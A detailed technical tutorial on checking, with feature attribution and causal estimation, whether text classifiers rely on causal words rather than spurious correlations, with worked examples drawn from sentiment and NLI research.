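# Checking with feature attribution whether a text classifier relies on causal words

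## What it means for a text classifier to rely on causal words

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text a label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic or harmless for an online comment. Developers train it on labelled examples, from which it learns to use whatever features of the text tend to occur with each label, whether or not they relate to what the label means. For example, a classifier might correctly label the review "A wonderful new film from Spielberg" as positive. A human reader would point to "wonderful" as the reason, but the classifier may have responded to "wonderful", to "Spielberg" or to both, and the label would be the same in each case.

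The contrast between these two words comes from Wang and Culotta (2020), *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*. They trained a logistic regression classifier, which adds up one fixed weight per word and converts the total into a probability, on sentences from film reviews. "Spielberg" received a strong positive weight because his films tend to get good reviews. The surname of the martial-arts actor Steven Seagal received a negative weight, larger in magnitude than that of "failure". These weights do little harm while new reviews resemble the old ones, but they push the classifier toward the wrong answer when Spielberg makes a bad film. In toxicity detection, a classifier can similarly learn to treat the names of ethnic groups as signs of toxicity, because harassers often target those groups.

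Researchers have since built classifiers meant to favour words like "wonderful". To show that they succeeded, they often score each word's contribution to a prediction and point out that the right words get high scores. The strength of this evidence depends on what "rely" means.

### Two causal questions

In this literature, "causal" can describe a word's link to the correct label or its link to the classifier's output. In the first sense, a word is causal if its meaning bears on the correct label, so that changing the word can change what the label should be. A spurious word is correlated with a label in the training data but has no bearing on the correct one. In the second sense, whether a word is causal is a fact about one trained model. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) make this distinction in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* when they discuss stress tests, in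 which a tester changes one detail of a text and observes the effect on the prediction. The test shows how the predicted label changes, but the tester's expectations are based on how the true label would change.

Either link can exist without the other. If a classifier has learned only directors' names, changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" in the review above flips the correct label but leaves the output unchanged. Replacing "Spielberg" with an unknown name lowers the output, even though the review is as favourable as before. The name is then a shortcut, a spurious word that the model has learned to use.

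Real classifiers tend to rely on both causal and non-causal words. A follow-up paper, *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020), reports a classifier that labelled "Really good movie" as negative. "Movie" has no bearing on whether the review is positive, but its weight of −0.236 cancelled the 0.231 weight of "good". The weight was negative because, in that data, "film" was associated with high ratings and "movie" with low ones.

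How often a word occurs with a label does not show whether the word is causal. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, illustrates this with a toy grammar for restaurant reviews. Sentences that praise pizza and sentences that criticize sushi each have probability (1+α)/4, and the two opposite combinations each have probability (1−α)/4. Half of all sentences are then about pizza, and a pizza sentence is positive with probability (1+α)/2. At α = 0.6 that is 80%, even though replacing "pizza" with another subject would not change the label. A causal word can also be uncorrelated with the label. If "was delicious", "was disappointing", "wasn't delicious" and "wasn't disappointing" are equally common, then "delicious" and "wasn't" each appear as often in positive sentences as in negative ones, even though changing either word flips the label.

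The meaning of "what the label should be" depends on how the label arose. If the label is the star rating that a reviewer gave, the opinion came first and produced the words, so editing the text afterwards does not change the rating. If the label is the number of "helpful" votes from other users, the text came first. Veitch and colleagues treat the two cases separately because they call for different training penalties. Eisenstein observes that one can often frame the same task in either direction, and he adopts the perspective of the annotator, who must read the text to choose a label. That perspective is the useful one for a check on causal words, where the question is whether a competent reader of the altered text would choose a different label.

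### Words that matter without settling the label

Many words are harder to sort than "wonderful" and "Spielberg", and Joshi, Pan and He (2022) explain why in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*. In their causal model, a common source, such as the writer of a review, produces all the words of a text, and each word may also affect the label. A word can therefore become associated with a label in two ways. The common source may influence both the word and the label. For example, search engines return positive reviews for famous films, so "Titanic" appears alongside positive labels without affecting them. The word itself may also affect the label, as "not" does when it reverses the meaning of an adjective.

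The routes often operate together. In natural language inference, a classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers who wrote contradicting sentences for datasets for this task often negated the original sentence, which made "not" more strongly associated with the contradiction label than its meaning justifies.

Joshi and colleagues separate the cases with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the word with another fitting word would change the label, in a text that has both the word and the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word would produce the label, in a text that lacks the word and has a different label. "Titanic" scores zero on both. "Not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, since its effect depends on what it negates. To check this, they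 had a language model replace words in a sample of 20 examples and relabelled the results by hand. They estimated a necessity of 0.8 for negation words and 0 for punctuation. The estimates are rough because the sample is small, but the gap between them is wide.

Joshi and colleagues define a feature as spurious if it is not sufficient, so they count "not" as spurious along with "Titanic", though they concede that the definition may be too strict for language. By the definition given earlier, "not" is a causal word, because changing it can change the correct label. But relying on a causal word can still be a shortcut. A classifier has to respond to "not" to handle negated sentences, but if it outputs "contradiction" whenever "not" appears, it has learned a shortcut.

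In the training data for MultiNLI, a standard inference dataset, 11,158 of the 14,671 examples with a negation word (76%) are contradictions, compared with 30% of the examples without one (Zhou and Zhu, 2024, *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*). A classifier that uses the meaning of "not" and one that uses only this correlation would both respond strongly to the word, so a high attribution score cannot tell them apart. Removing the word does not help much either, as Joshi and colleagues point out, because the correct label is then likely to change too.

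Context can also change whether a word is causal, which a fixed word list cannot capture. In "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", the title conveys the reviewer's opinion. If an angry woman remarks "This will not work!", the word "not" doesn't affect whether the sentence contradicts the claim that she was happy.

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that in language understanding every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. This includes the correlation between "amazing" and praise, because negation or sarcasm can reverse it and a competent reader would not decide from the word alone. They accept that using "amazing" makes sense if the goal is an accurate sentiment classifier, but they object to calling this understanding. Eisenstein replies that "amazing" still differs from "pizza" because its correlation with praise should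 survive a change of domain better. Reviewers who dislike pizza are much easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint.

Eisenstein's distinction seems more useful for checking a review classifier, but he argues that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the domain. His own analysis also gives no ground for treating the negation differently from the adjective. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, likewise found several competing definitions of "spurious correlation" in use. A finding about "causal words" therefore always depends on which words someone has chosen to count as causal.

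### Reliance, attribution, plausibility and faithfulness

A classifier's reliance on a feature of the text is how much its output changes when that feature changes and the rest of the text stays fixed. Veitch and colleagues use the term "counterfactual invariance" for zero reliance. If X(z) is a review with one actor's name in it and X(z′) is the same review with another, an invariant classifier f satisfies f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)). This must hold for each individual text, so averages can hide a violation. A classifier might give the same mean score to reviews with and without "Spielberg" while the name raises some scores and lowers others. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) shows more generally that statistical independence between a feature and the predictions does not limit how far the classifier can be from invariance.

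In logistic regression, a word's weight shows directly how much the classifier relies on it. Wang and Culotta found that "free" had a weight of −1.41 in a classifier of book reviews, because the word is frequent in negative ones. After they added training texts with causal words replaced by antonyms and the labels reversed, the weight was −0.919. They describe the new classifier as making "meaningful and trustworthy predictions by emphasizing causal features". The weight did move toward zero, but the classifier still relies a lot on a word that has no bearing on whether a review is positive. Adding "free" to a review now multiplies the odds of a positive label by about 0.40, compared with about 0.24 before.

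A neural network has no single weight per word, since the effect of each word depends on the others around it. Researchers therefore use attribution, which gives each input word a score meant to measure how much it contributed to one prediction. Methods such as SHAP and LIME run the classifier on many versions of a text with some words hidden, then divide the credit for the prediction among the words. The scores usually appear as a heat-map, with strongly credited words in darker colour. They describe one prediction on one text, so a claim about the classifier as a whole requires an average over many texts.

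In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urge researchers to distinguish plausible attributions from faithful ones. An attribution is plausible if it agrees with human rationales, the words that an annotator marks as the reason for a label, and faithful if it agrees with what the model uses. For the classifier that relies only on directors' names, a heat-map centred on "wonderful" would be plausible but unfaithful. A tester needs the one centred on "Spielberg", even though it would look wrong to a reader.

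Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgement of a heat-map can measure only plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the heat-map. They imagine an explanation system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system but learn nothing about how the classifier works. They also doubt that any method is faithful everywhere, and would rather ask whether it is faithful enough for a given model and task.

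A list of causal words records what people think should decide the label. When attributions fall on the listed words, they match that opinion, which shows only that the attributions are plausible. To conclude that the model relies on those words, the tester needs separate grounds for believing the attributions.

### From attributions to trust

Zhou and Zhu use this argument to evaluate a method that retrains the last layer of a classifier to favour causal features. They tested it on beer reviews that combine a comment on the palate, whose rating is the label, with a comment on either appearance or aroma. In the training data, comments on appearance go with low palate ratings and comments on aroma with high ones. Over 200 test reviews, the mean absolute SHAP value on the spurious comments was about 0.0016 after ordinary training and 0.000185 after their retraining. They interpret values nearer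 zero as less reliance on those comments.

Their accuracy figures partly support this reading. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of label and spurious feature, rose from 0.900 to 0.930 in a single run. But another method in the same comparison, which gives extra weight to examples that a first model got wrong, also had a worst-group accuracy of 0.900. Its SHAP values on the spurious comments were 0.0025 to 0.0031, well above those of ordinary training. If the SHAP values track reliance, one would expect that method to do worse.

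Written out in full, the argument from attributions to trust has five steps, and each needs an assumption.

1. Someone sorts the words into causal and spurious. This assumes that the sorters judge correctly and that a word keeps its status from one text to the next. Wang and Culotta report 96% raw agreement between two annotators, which is reassuring about clear cases but does not help with a word whose role depends on context.
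2. A method computes attributions. The assumption is that the scores describe the model and not merely correlations in the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict mortality without giving it body mass index. One variant of Shapley values, the calculation behind SHAP, still credited body mass index, because it correlates with features that the model did use. Another variant gave it zero.
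3. The attributions turn out higher on causal words. Comparing totals in this way assumes that each word makes a contribution of its own that one can add to the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption and decline to endorse it. "Not good" is a simple case where it fails.
4. Therefore the model relies on the causal words. This takes faithfulness for granted: the output would change if a high-scoring word changed, and would hardly move if a low-scoring one did. Even then, "higher on causal words" is a comparison. A spurious word with half the weight of a causal one can still decide a close case.
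5. Therefore people can trust the model. Here the assumption is that no shortcut lies outside the list and that the model combines the causal words properly. Joshi and colleagues note that a model may fail to learn double negation even when nothing in the training data misleads it. Such a classifier could put all its attribution on "not" and "bad" and still take "not bad at all" for a complaint.

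## Identifying causal words and training a classifier to favour them

Checking whether a classifier relies on causal words requires first deciding which words are causal, and that decision can be wrong. Some researchers have people sort the words, while others estimate from the training data how much each word affects the label. Many then use the sorted list to train a classifier, so a mistake in the list can affect both the classifier and the check on it.

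### Asking people

Omar Zaidan and colleagues used human rationales to train text classifiers in 2007. Explanation regularisation later applied the same idea by penalising a model when its attributions differ from the rationales. Because annotators mark rationales in the text itself, a word can be part of the rationale in one text but not in another. Wang and Culotta give the example of "joke", which is positive in a sentence about a man who tells funny jokes but negative in "This movie is a joke".

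Showing annotators a list of words without the texts is cheaper. Wang and Culotta had two people judge whether each word would, all else being equal, be a determining factor in the label. This gave 174 causal and 90 spurious words for sentences from IMDB film reviews, and 100 causal and 119 spurious words for Amazon reviews of Kindle books. Most disagreements came from slang and abbreviations. But such a list has to label "joke" the same way in every text. Ready-made dictionaries have the same problem and also miss words that matter only in one domain. Wang and Culotta tried one with 2,724 positive and 5,078 negative words, and it lacked "typo", which is a complaint in a book review.

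People can also identify causal words by editing text. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowdworkers to make as few changes as possible to about 2,500 film reviews so that the opposite label applied to each. The words the workers changed are those they took to be causal. Several experiments below use the edited reviews as a test set.

### Comparing similar sentences

To reduce the labour, Wang and Culotta used matching, a statistical method. When nobody has run a controlled trial of a drug, a statistician can pair each patient who took it with a similar patient who did not, and compare their outcomes. Wang and Culotta treat the presence of a word w as the drug and the label as the outcome.

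For each sentence s that contains w, they removed w and kept up to five words on either side. BERT, a pretrained language model, turned this context into a list of numbers. They then searched the sentences without w, leaving out one word from each in the same way, for the context with the most similar numbers. If s* is the sentence they found, and labels are +1 for positive and −1 for negative, the estimated effect of the word is

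τ_w = (1/N) Σ (y_s − y_s*),

where the sum runs over the N sentences that contain w. The result lies between −2 and 2. Wang and Culotta call it the average treatment effect, although a statistician would call it the effect on the treated, since it averages only over sentences that have the word.

The pairs below are invented.

| Sentence with the word | Label | Closest match without it | Label | Difference |
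|---|---|---|---|---|
| a **wonderful** film about ageing | +1 | a tedious film about ageing | −1 | 2 |
| the acting is **wonderful** throughout | +1 | the acting is wooden throughout | −1 | 2 |
| **wonderful** songs and a fine cast | +1 | catchy songs and a fine cast | +1 | 0 |
| it could have been **wonderful** | −1 | it could have been shorter | −1 | 0 |
| **Spielberg** directs with real warmth | +1 | Okafor directs with real warmth | +1 | 0 |
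| a delightful film from **Spielberg** | +1 | a delightful film from Lindqvist | +1 | 0 |
| **Spielberg** returns to science fiction | +1 | Moreau returns to science fiction | −1 | 2 |
| even **Spielberg** cannot save this script | −1 | even the score cannot save this script | −1 | 0 |

For "wonderful" the average is (2 + 2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1, and for "Spielberg" it is (0 + 0 + 2 + 0)/4 = 0.5. This ranks the words correctly, but both values are inaccurate. The third "wonderful" pair adds nothing because the word in the matched sentence is also favourable. The third "Spielberg" pair adds 2 although neither sentence expresses an opinion. Their labels differ because the critics were judging different films, but the average includes that difference as if the name had caused it.

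The same problem occurs in real data. Wang and Culotta compared four causal and four spurious words, all with large weights, and found very similar estimated effects. The quality of the matches differed more clearly between the two groups, so Wang and Culotta trained a second classifier to predict from a word's features whether annotators would call it causal. These features included the estimated effect, the same effect computed from only the five closest matches, several measures of match similarity, and the word's weight in the original sentence classifier.

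They scored this word classifier by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen causal word above a randomly chosen spurious one. Guessing gives 0.5. The classifier reached 0.776 on IMDB, 0.657 on Kindle, 0.823 on Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity and 0.686 on toxic tweets. When it was trained on one dataset and tested on another of the same type, the scores were 0.741, 0.699, 0.726 and 0.744. It is useful for narrowing down a list that a person will then read, but not accurate enough to sort words unattended, since at 0.657 it ranks about a third of causal-spurious pairs in the wrong order.

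In the IMDB word classifier, average match similarity had a coefficient of 1.3, compared with 0.8 for the estimated effect, possibly because opinion words tend to occur in stock phrases ("it's refreshing to see a movie that") that have many near-copies in the data. If so, the classifier has partly learned where opinion words appear, which correlates with being causal here but may not in other tasks. Wang and Culotta trace many of its errors to causal words that were too rare to have good matches.

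### Necessity and sufficiency

Even with perfect matches, a causal word can have a small average effect. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, give the example "This movie is excellent and marvelous". The sentence is still positive without "excellent", so the word appears to have no effect. On the Kindle reviews, they measured how the average effect of positive words varied with the balance of positive and negative words in the rest of the sentence. Labels were 0 and 1, so effects could range from −1 to 1. The effect was 0.547 when the rest was balanced, and 0.459, 0.289 and 0.239 when it had one, two and three more positive words than negative ones. For negative words, the effect shrank from −0.493 to −0.207. A fixed cut-off on the effect would therefore discard causal words that tend to appear alongside other positive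 words.

Their method, CPNS, ranks words by the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, which Joshi and colleagues used to separate "Titanic" from "not". Let T be 1 if a text contains the word and 0 if it does not, and let Y be the label. Write Y(1) for the label the text would have with the word and Y(0) for the label it would have without it. For a positive word,

PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | T = 1, Y = 1)

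PS = P(Y(1) = 1 | T = 0, Y = 0).

PN concerns losing the label when the word goes, and PS gaining it when the word is added.

Nobody can observe Y(0) and Y(1) for the same text, so both quantities need assumptions. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that two are enough. Exogeneity means that nothing else makes texts with the word differ in label from texts without it. Monotonicity means that adding the word never turns a positive text negative. If p₁ is the share of positive labels among texts with the word and p₀ the share among texts without it, then

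PN = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ and PS = (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀).

Cheng and colleagues apply equivalent formulas with the rest of the text held fixed. Both fractions have the ordinary average effect as their numerator, so they might shrink with it. Suppose adding "excellent" to a lukewarm sentence raises the chance of a positive label from 0.3 to 0.9. The effect is 0.6, PN is 0.67 and PS is 0.86. In a sentence that is already enthusiastic, the word might raise the chance from 0.85 to 0.98. The effect and PN both fall to 0.13, while PS barely changes, at 0.87. Only PS, the measure of sufficiency, avoids the shrinkage. PN falls because it measures necessity, and "excellent" is unnecessary in a sentence that also has "marvelous".

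CPNS nevertheless adds necessity and sufficiency together. Cheng and colleagues report the best accuracy when both have equal weight, but they tried only ratios between 0.5 and 1.5, so they did not test sufficiency alone. They also compared the ranking with a list of causal words that a language model had produced and people had checked. Across three datasets, CPNS agreed with the list better than four methods of estimating effects did, with a best AUC above 0.8, but the list records opinion, partly from a language model.

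### Removing words and adding counterfactual texts

The simplest way to use a sorted list is to delete the spurious words and retrain. Wang and Culotta removed words in order of their predicted probability of being spurious and tracked two groups of test sentences. The spurious word points to the wrong label in the minority group, as in a bad review of a Spielberg film, and to the right label in the majority group. AUC on the minority group rose by up to 0.20 for IMDB and 0.30 for Kindle, but it fell by about 0.20 on the majority group. Because the majority group was larger, the overall score gradually declined. Deletion guarantees that this kind of classifier does not respond to the deleted words, but it does not guarantee anything about how the classifier handles the remaining words.

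In their follow-up paper, Wang and Culotta kept all the words and added training texts. They also matched contexts more strictly. For each strongly weighted word, they searched texts with the opposite label for the most similar context with another strongly weighted word in its place. "This was an amazing book" matched "This was a boring book" with a similarity of 0.977. If the best match exceeded 0.95, they called the word causal. The annotators agreed on 27 of the 32 words selected this way for the film reviews, and on 19 of 23 for Kindle.

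Though precise, the rule missed many of the 76 causal words that annotators had found among the Kindle candidates. A high similarity score also doesn't guarantee that only one word differs. "It was a boring read" matched "The book was great and long" with a score of 0.998. The rule can also accept two spurious words because they were matched with each other. If one film "from Spielberg" had a good review and one "from Seagal" a bad one, both names could pass.

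They then used the causal words to generate the training texts that reduced the weight of "free". For a negative review of a free, boring book, they added a positive version about a free, interesting one. The table gives the accuracy of logistic regression on the original test reviews and on versions that people edited to reverse the label. The IMDB columns are for full-length reviews.

| Counterfactual texts added to training | IMDB original | IMDB edited | Kindle original | Kindle edited |
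|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.816 | 0.615 | 0.888 | 0.514 |
| Generated from automatically selected causal words | 0.742 | 0.744 | 0.866 | 0.624 |
| Generated from causal words that annotators picked among strongly weighted ones | 0.760 | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.662 |
| Generated from causal words that annotators picked from the whole vocabulary | 0.773 | 0.857 | 0.752 | 0.720 |
| Written by people | 0.818 | 0.869 | – | – |

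The gains on edited reviews are large, and they are better evidence of reliance on causal words than any inspection of weights, because the editors changed the words that determine the label and left most others alone. Wang and Culotta explain the losses on the original reviews by noting that spurious correlations still help there, but that can't be the full explanation. Some of the loss probably comes from clumsy antonyms, since counterfactuals written by people brought the largest improvement on the edited IMDB reviews and caused no loss on the original ones. With an LSTM, a neural network that reads words in order, automatically generated counterfactuals brought a gain of less than 4 points on the edited IMDB reviews (0.700 to 0.737) and a loss of 12 on the originals (0.811 to 0.691).

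### Contrastive training

A contrastive method trains the model's internal representation of a text, the list of numbers from which it computes the label. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *C2L*, make two altered copies of each training text. One hides a causal word behind a mask and the other hides a non-causal word. Training then pulls the original's representation toward the copy that kept its causal word and pushes it away from the copy that lost it. If d is the distance between representations, x⁺ the copy without a non-causal word and x⁻ the copy without a causal one, the extra loss is

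max(0, 1 + d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻)).

It reaches zero once x⁻ is farther from the original than x⁺ by a margin of at least 1.

To choose the causal word, they first trained an ordinary classifier and ranked words by gradient, which measures how sensitive the loss is to a small change in a word's representation. They then used BERT to generate four replacements for the top word, and ran the classifier on the four new texts. If the predictions split evenly between the two labels, they counted the word as causal. Otherwise they tested the next word. In one sentence about celebrity cameos that "do not automatically equal laughs", "celebrity" ranked highest by gradient, but "not" was the word chosen after the replacement test.

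After training on 1,700 original film reviews, BERT scored 92.6% on the edited reviews with C2L and 89.3% without it. On edited pairs for natural language inference, the scores were 54.5% and 52.7%, with a spread of about two points across three runs. C2L also came first or tied for first in all eight tests outside the training domain. For example, when trained on food reviews and tested on film reviews, it scored 84.8% against 82.8%.

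These results are weaker evidence for the value of sorting words into causal and spurious ones than they seem. BERT alone scored almost as well on the edited film reviews as on the original ones (90.6%), so there was little shortcut use to remove. A version that masked the word with the highest gradient, without testing any replacements, reached 91.9%, so most of the improvement on that test came without the step meant to tell causal words from spurious ones.

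CPNS uses a similar loss, but compares the text with one copy that lacks all its spurious words and another that lacks all its causal words. It had the highest accuracy in 14 of 18 combinations of pretrained model, training set and a different test set. It came third with the model RoBERTa trained on film reviews and tested on food reviews, although Cheng and colleagues claim first or second place in every combination. Its accuracy there was 90.71%, less than 0.15 points behind each of the two rivals that beat it. As printed, minimizing the contrastive loss would move the text away from the copy without spurious words, which is the reverse of the stated aim, so anyone reimplementing CPNS should check the sign of that loss.

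### Training toward an estimated effect

So far every method has forced each word into one of two groups. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, object that some words deserve a little influence. A rating such as "8/10" inside a film review helps when the rest of the text is ambiguous, and misleads when the reviewer goes on to condemn the film. They propose to estimate the word's true effect τ on the label and to train the classifier f to match it, by adding a penalty of the form

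λ (f(X, 1) − f(X, 0) − τ)²,

where X is the rest of the text, 1 and 0 mean that the word is present or absent, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With τ = 0 this amounts to removing the word's influence.

The result then depends on how well τ is estimated. Averaging f(X, 1) − f(X, 0) from an ordinary classifier would carry any shortcut it has learned into the estimate. The standard remedy adds the classifier's errors back in, with more weight on errors for texts where the word's presence or absence is surprising. The weights have the probability of the word, given the rest of the text, in the denominator. A word like "kill" almost never occurs in an account of a happy event. If its probability there is 0.001, an account that does contain it gets a weight of 1,000 and can dominate the estimate. Statisticians call this problem a lack of overlap. Bansal and Sharma avoid the division by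 training a model to output the weights directly, a technique based on the Riesz representation theorem. This makes the estimate more stable but doesn't make up for the shortage of such texts in the data.

*CausalSent Interpretable Sentiment Classification with RieszNet* (Frees and Pollack, 2025) builds on this method. Its network has a shared language model with two outputs, one for sentiment and one for the weights. Frees and Pollack tested it by adding an arbitrary word, such as "artichoke", to the start of some film reviews and changing labels at random so that the word had a known effect of −0.5, −0.25, 0.25 or 0.5. The average error was between 9.7% and 22.4% of the true effect. Bansal and Sharma's method had errors of 31% to 59% in their own low-overlap tests, but those tests used a different dataset.

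That accuracy depended on using a simple linear layer for the sentiment output. With a more flexible layer, the estimate for a true effect of 0.5 was 0.03. Letting the language model adapt during training improved sentiment prediction but pushed some estimates outside the possible range of −1 to 1. On Civil Comments, a set of online comments rated for toxicity, the same set-up without new tuning got the direction and order of the effects right but overestimated their size by about 1.5 to 3 times. Frees and Pollack call this error unacceptable. It would matter even more in training, where the penalty would push the classifier to rely on the word up to three times as much as it should.

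For real reviews, they estimated that "love" raises the chance of a positive label by 2.9 percentage points, although reviews with the word are 18.4 points more likely to be positive than reviews without it. The lower figure is believable because many of the reviews they sampled use "love" to describe the plot, but there is no known answer to compare it with. They also concede that the overlap assumption fails for their data and that putting a stray word in front of a review creates texts that nobody would write.

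Zhou and Zhu's Causally Calibrated Robust Classifier, which retrains the last layer, is another attempt to reweight features by their estimated causal role.

### Negation and phrases

Averaging a word's effect over texts can hide that it matters in every one of them. In Eisenstein's example of four equally common verdicts, matching "wasn't delicious" with "was delicious" gives a difference of −2, and matching "wasn't disappointing" with "was disappointing" gives +2. The average effect of "wasn't" is therefore zero, the same as for a word with no bearing on the label.

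The formulas for necessity and sufficiency fail in the same case. Half of the texts are positive whether or not they contain "wasn't", so p₁ − p₀ = 0 and both formulas return zero. But changing "wasn't disappointing" to "was disappointing" always makes the text negative, so the true probability of necessity is 1. The formulas fail because they assume monotonicity, and "wasn't" makes some texts more positive and others more negative. Tian and Pearl show that without monotonicity the formula for the probability of necessity gives only a lower bound, and here that bound is zero, which is uninformative. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that "not", "never" and "hardly" violate their assumption, but expect this to affect only a few sentences. That seems optimistic for reviews, where "not bad" and "never boring" are ordinary praise.

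C2L avoids the cancellation because it assesses words separately in each text, but like all the methods above, it tests only one word at a time. In "the jokes fall flat", the phrase "fall flat" expresses the criticism, and neither word means much alone. Replacing "flat" with an antonym produces nonsense, but the generated training text would still have a positive label. Whether "ages" is causal depends on whether a film is "one for the ages" or suitable for children of all ages. Wang and Culotta's word classifier and annotators disagreed on this word, among others. Frees and Pollack had the same difficulty with "love", whose occurrences in their sample included "falls in love", the film title *Love Actually* and "thriller-lover".

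*The Confounder Trap* (2026), on estimating the effects of text on readers, distinguishes the effect of one attribute that a reader perceives, with the others held fixed, from the effect of assigning the whole document a different label. Swapping a word inside an idiom usually changes several attributes at once, so when checking a classifier it is safer to treat "fall flat" or "not bad" as a single feature than to split it into words and classify each.

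### Word lists taken from the model under test

All four word-sorting projects used a classifier to choose candidate words. Wang and Culotta considered only words whose weight exceeded a threshold, Choi and colleagues started from gradients, and Cheng and colleagues took the words most strongly associated with each label in an initial model. This saves work and is reasonable for finding shortcuts, since a shortcut does harm only if it influences the model, but it becomes a problem when the same words are later used to check the model.

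A classifier trained on reviews with shuffled labels learns nothing about sentiment, but some words still get large weights by chance. Suppose a tester takes the words with the largest weights, has annotators keep those that express an opinion, and compares their attributions with those of all other words. The opinion words will have larger attributions because the tester chose them for their large weights. Comparing them only with spurious words that passed the same weight threshold removes this advantage, but leaves out all words below the threshold.

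Words with weights below the selection threshold can still decide predictions. In the misclassified review "Really good movie", "good" and "movie" both had absolute weights below 0.4, the lowest threshold that Wang and Culotta used in that study, so neither the causal word "good" nor the spurious word "movie" would have been selected. In the full-length IMDB reviews that their retrained classifier corrected, the weight of the average non-causal word changed by only 0.01, but the changes added up to 0.734 per review.

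C2L is circular in a different way. Its replacement test checks whether the classifier's prediction changes, so it measures the classifier's reliance on a word, not whether replacing the word would change the correct label. If the classifier has learned that Spielberg's name means a good review, replacing it with other directors' names may well split the predictions for the four texts evenly, and C2L then treats the name as causal. Using four texts makes the decision less sensitive to individual mistakes, as Choi and colleagues argue, when those mistakes are random, but a shortcut affects all four texts in the same direction.

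Using the same list for both training and checking is also circular. Wang and Culotta report that the weight of "awesome" rose from 0.584 to 1.838 after they added counterfactual texts, and they use such changes to explain the improved robustness. But they made those texts by swapping the listed words for their antonyms and reversing the labels, so the listed words were bound to become better predictors. If the list had wrongly included "Spielberg", with "Seagal" as its antonym, the weight of "Spielberg" would have risen too. Accuracy on reviews that other people edited is not circular in this way.

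A tester can avoid most of this by having people mark causal words in the test texts without seeing the model's weights or attributions, and by keeping those marks out of training. Searching without the weights can find many more causal words. For the full-length IMDB reviews, Wang and Culotta's annotators found 65 among the words selected using the classifier's weights, and 282 when they went through the whole vocabulary.

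## Measuring how much attribution falls on causal and other words

Once people have marked the causal words in a set of test texts, a tester can measure how much of a classifier's attribution falls on them. The tester has to choose an output to explain, an attribution method, and a replacement for any word that the method hides. The tester then has to choose how to merge the scores into one per word and how to summarise them over all the texts. Each of these choices can change the result.

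### The output to explain

A classifier with two labels typically computes a single number, the logit, and turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). With more labels, it computes one logit per label, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to 1. An attribution method can divide up either a logit or a probability. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) notes that work in this area often leaves unclear which one it explains.

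Probabilities are awkward to attribute because they level off. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) gives an example in which the logit is x₁ + x₂ and both inputs start at 0, which makes the probability 0.5. If x₁ alone rises to 50, the probability rises to almost 1 and x₁ gets the whole increase of 0.5. If both inputs rise to 100, each gets only 0.25 because the probability cannot exceed 1, although each adds twice as much to the logit as x₁ did before. In the same way, each favourable word in a rave review can get a smaller score than the only favourable word in a lukewarm review.

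Logits do not level off, but part of a logit may have no effect on the prediction. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the softmax probabilities unchanged. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses this to alter an image classifier so that heat-maps based on its logits change while its predictions stay the same. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) points out that a logit can also respond to evidence that several labels share. Explaining the log odds of a label, ln(p/(1 − p)), avoids the problem of shifted logits and reduces the problem of shared evidence. With two softmax labels, the log odds are the difference between the two logits.

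If the classifier is a generative language model that writes its label as text, *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) proposes explaining the log probability of the original answer. A tester who can see only the output text can instead use the similarity between the new answer and the original. This target is cruder because the answer may stay the same while its probability falls.

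### Attribution methods

Let F(x) be the chosen output for a text x of n words, and let φᵢ be the score of word i. The table shows how much computation each common method needs and whether it satisfies completeness, which means that the scores sum to F(x) minus the output for the baseline. The baseline is the input that represents the absence of all the words.

| Method | Runs of the classifier per text | Completeness |
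|---|---|---|
| Word deletion | n + 1 | No |
| Input times gradient | 1, plus a gradient calculation | No |
| Integrated gradients | Usually 20 to 300, each with a gradient | Yes, approximately |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | Yes |
| Kernel SHAP | Sampled subsets × background texts | Yes |
| LIME | Often thousands | No |
| Attention rollout | 1 | No |

Word deletion scores a word by how much the output falls without it:

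φᵢ = F(x) − F(x without word i).

Abnar and Zuidema (*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, 2020) use a version of deletion that replaces each word in turn with a marker for unknown words. Of all the methods, deletion comes closest to the definition of reliance, because it measures how the classifier responds to an actual change in the text. But it changes only one word at a time, so both words in "excellent and marvelous" can score near zero even if the prediction depends entirely on the pair.

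Gradient methods use the network's internal arithmetic instead. A neural network represents word i as an embedding, a list of numbers eᵢ, and the gradient gives the rate at which the output changes with each number. Input times gradient multiplies the two and adds up the results over the positions d of the list:

φᵢ = Σ_d eᵢ,d · ∂F/∂eᵢ,d.

This assumes that the slope stays the same from the text down to an input of zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a simple counterexample. A function rises from 0 to 1 as its only input x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so x gets a score of zero even though the whole output is due to it.

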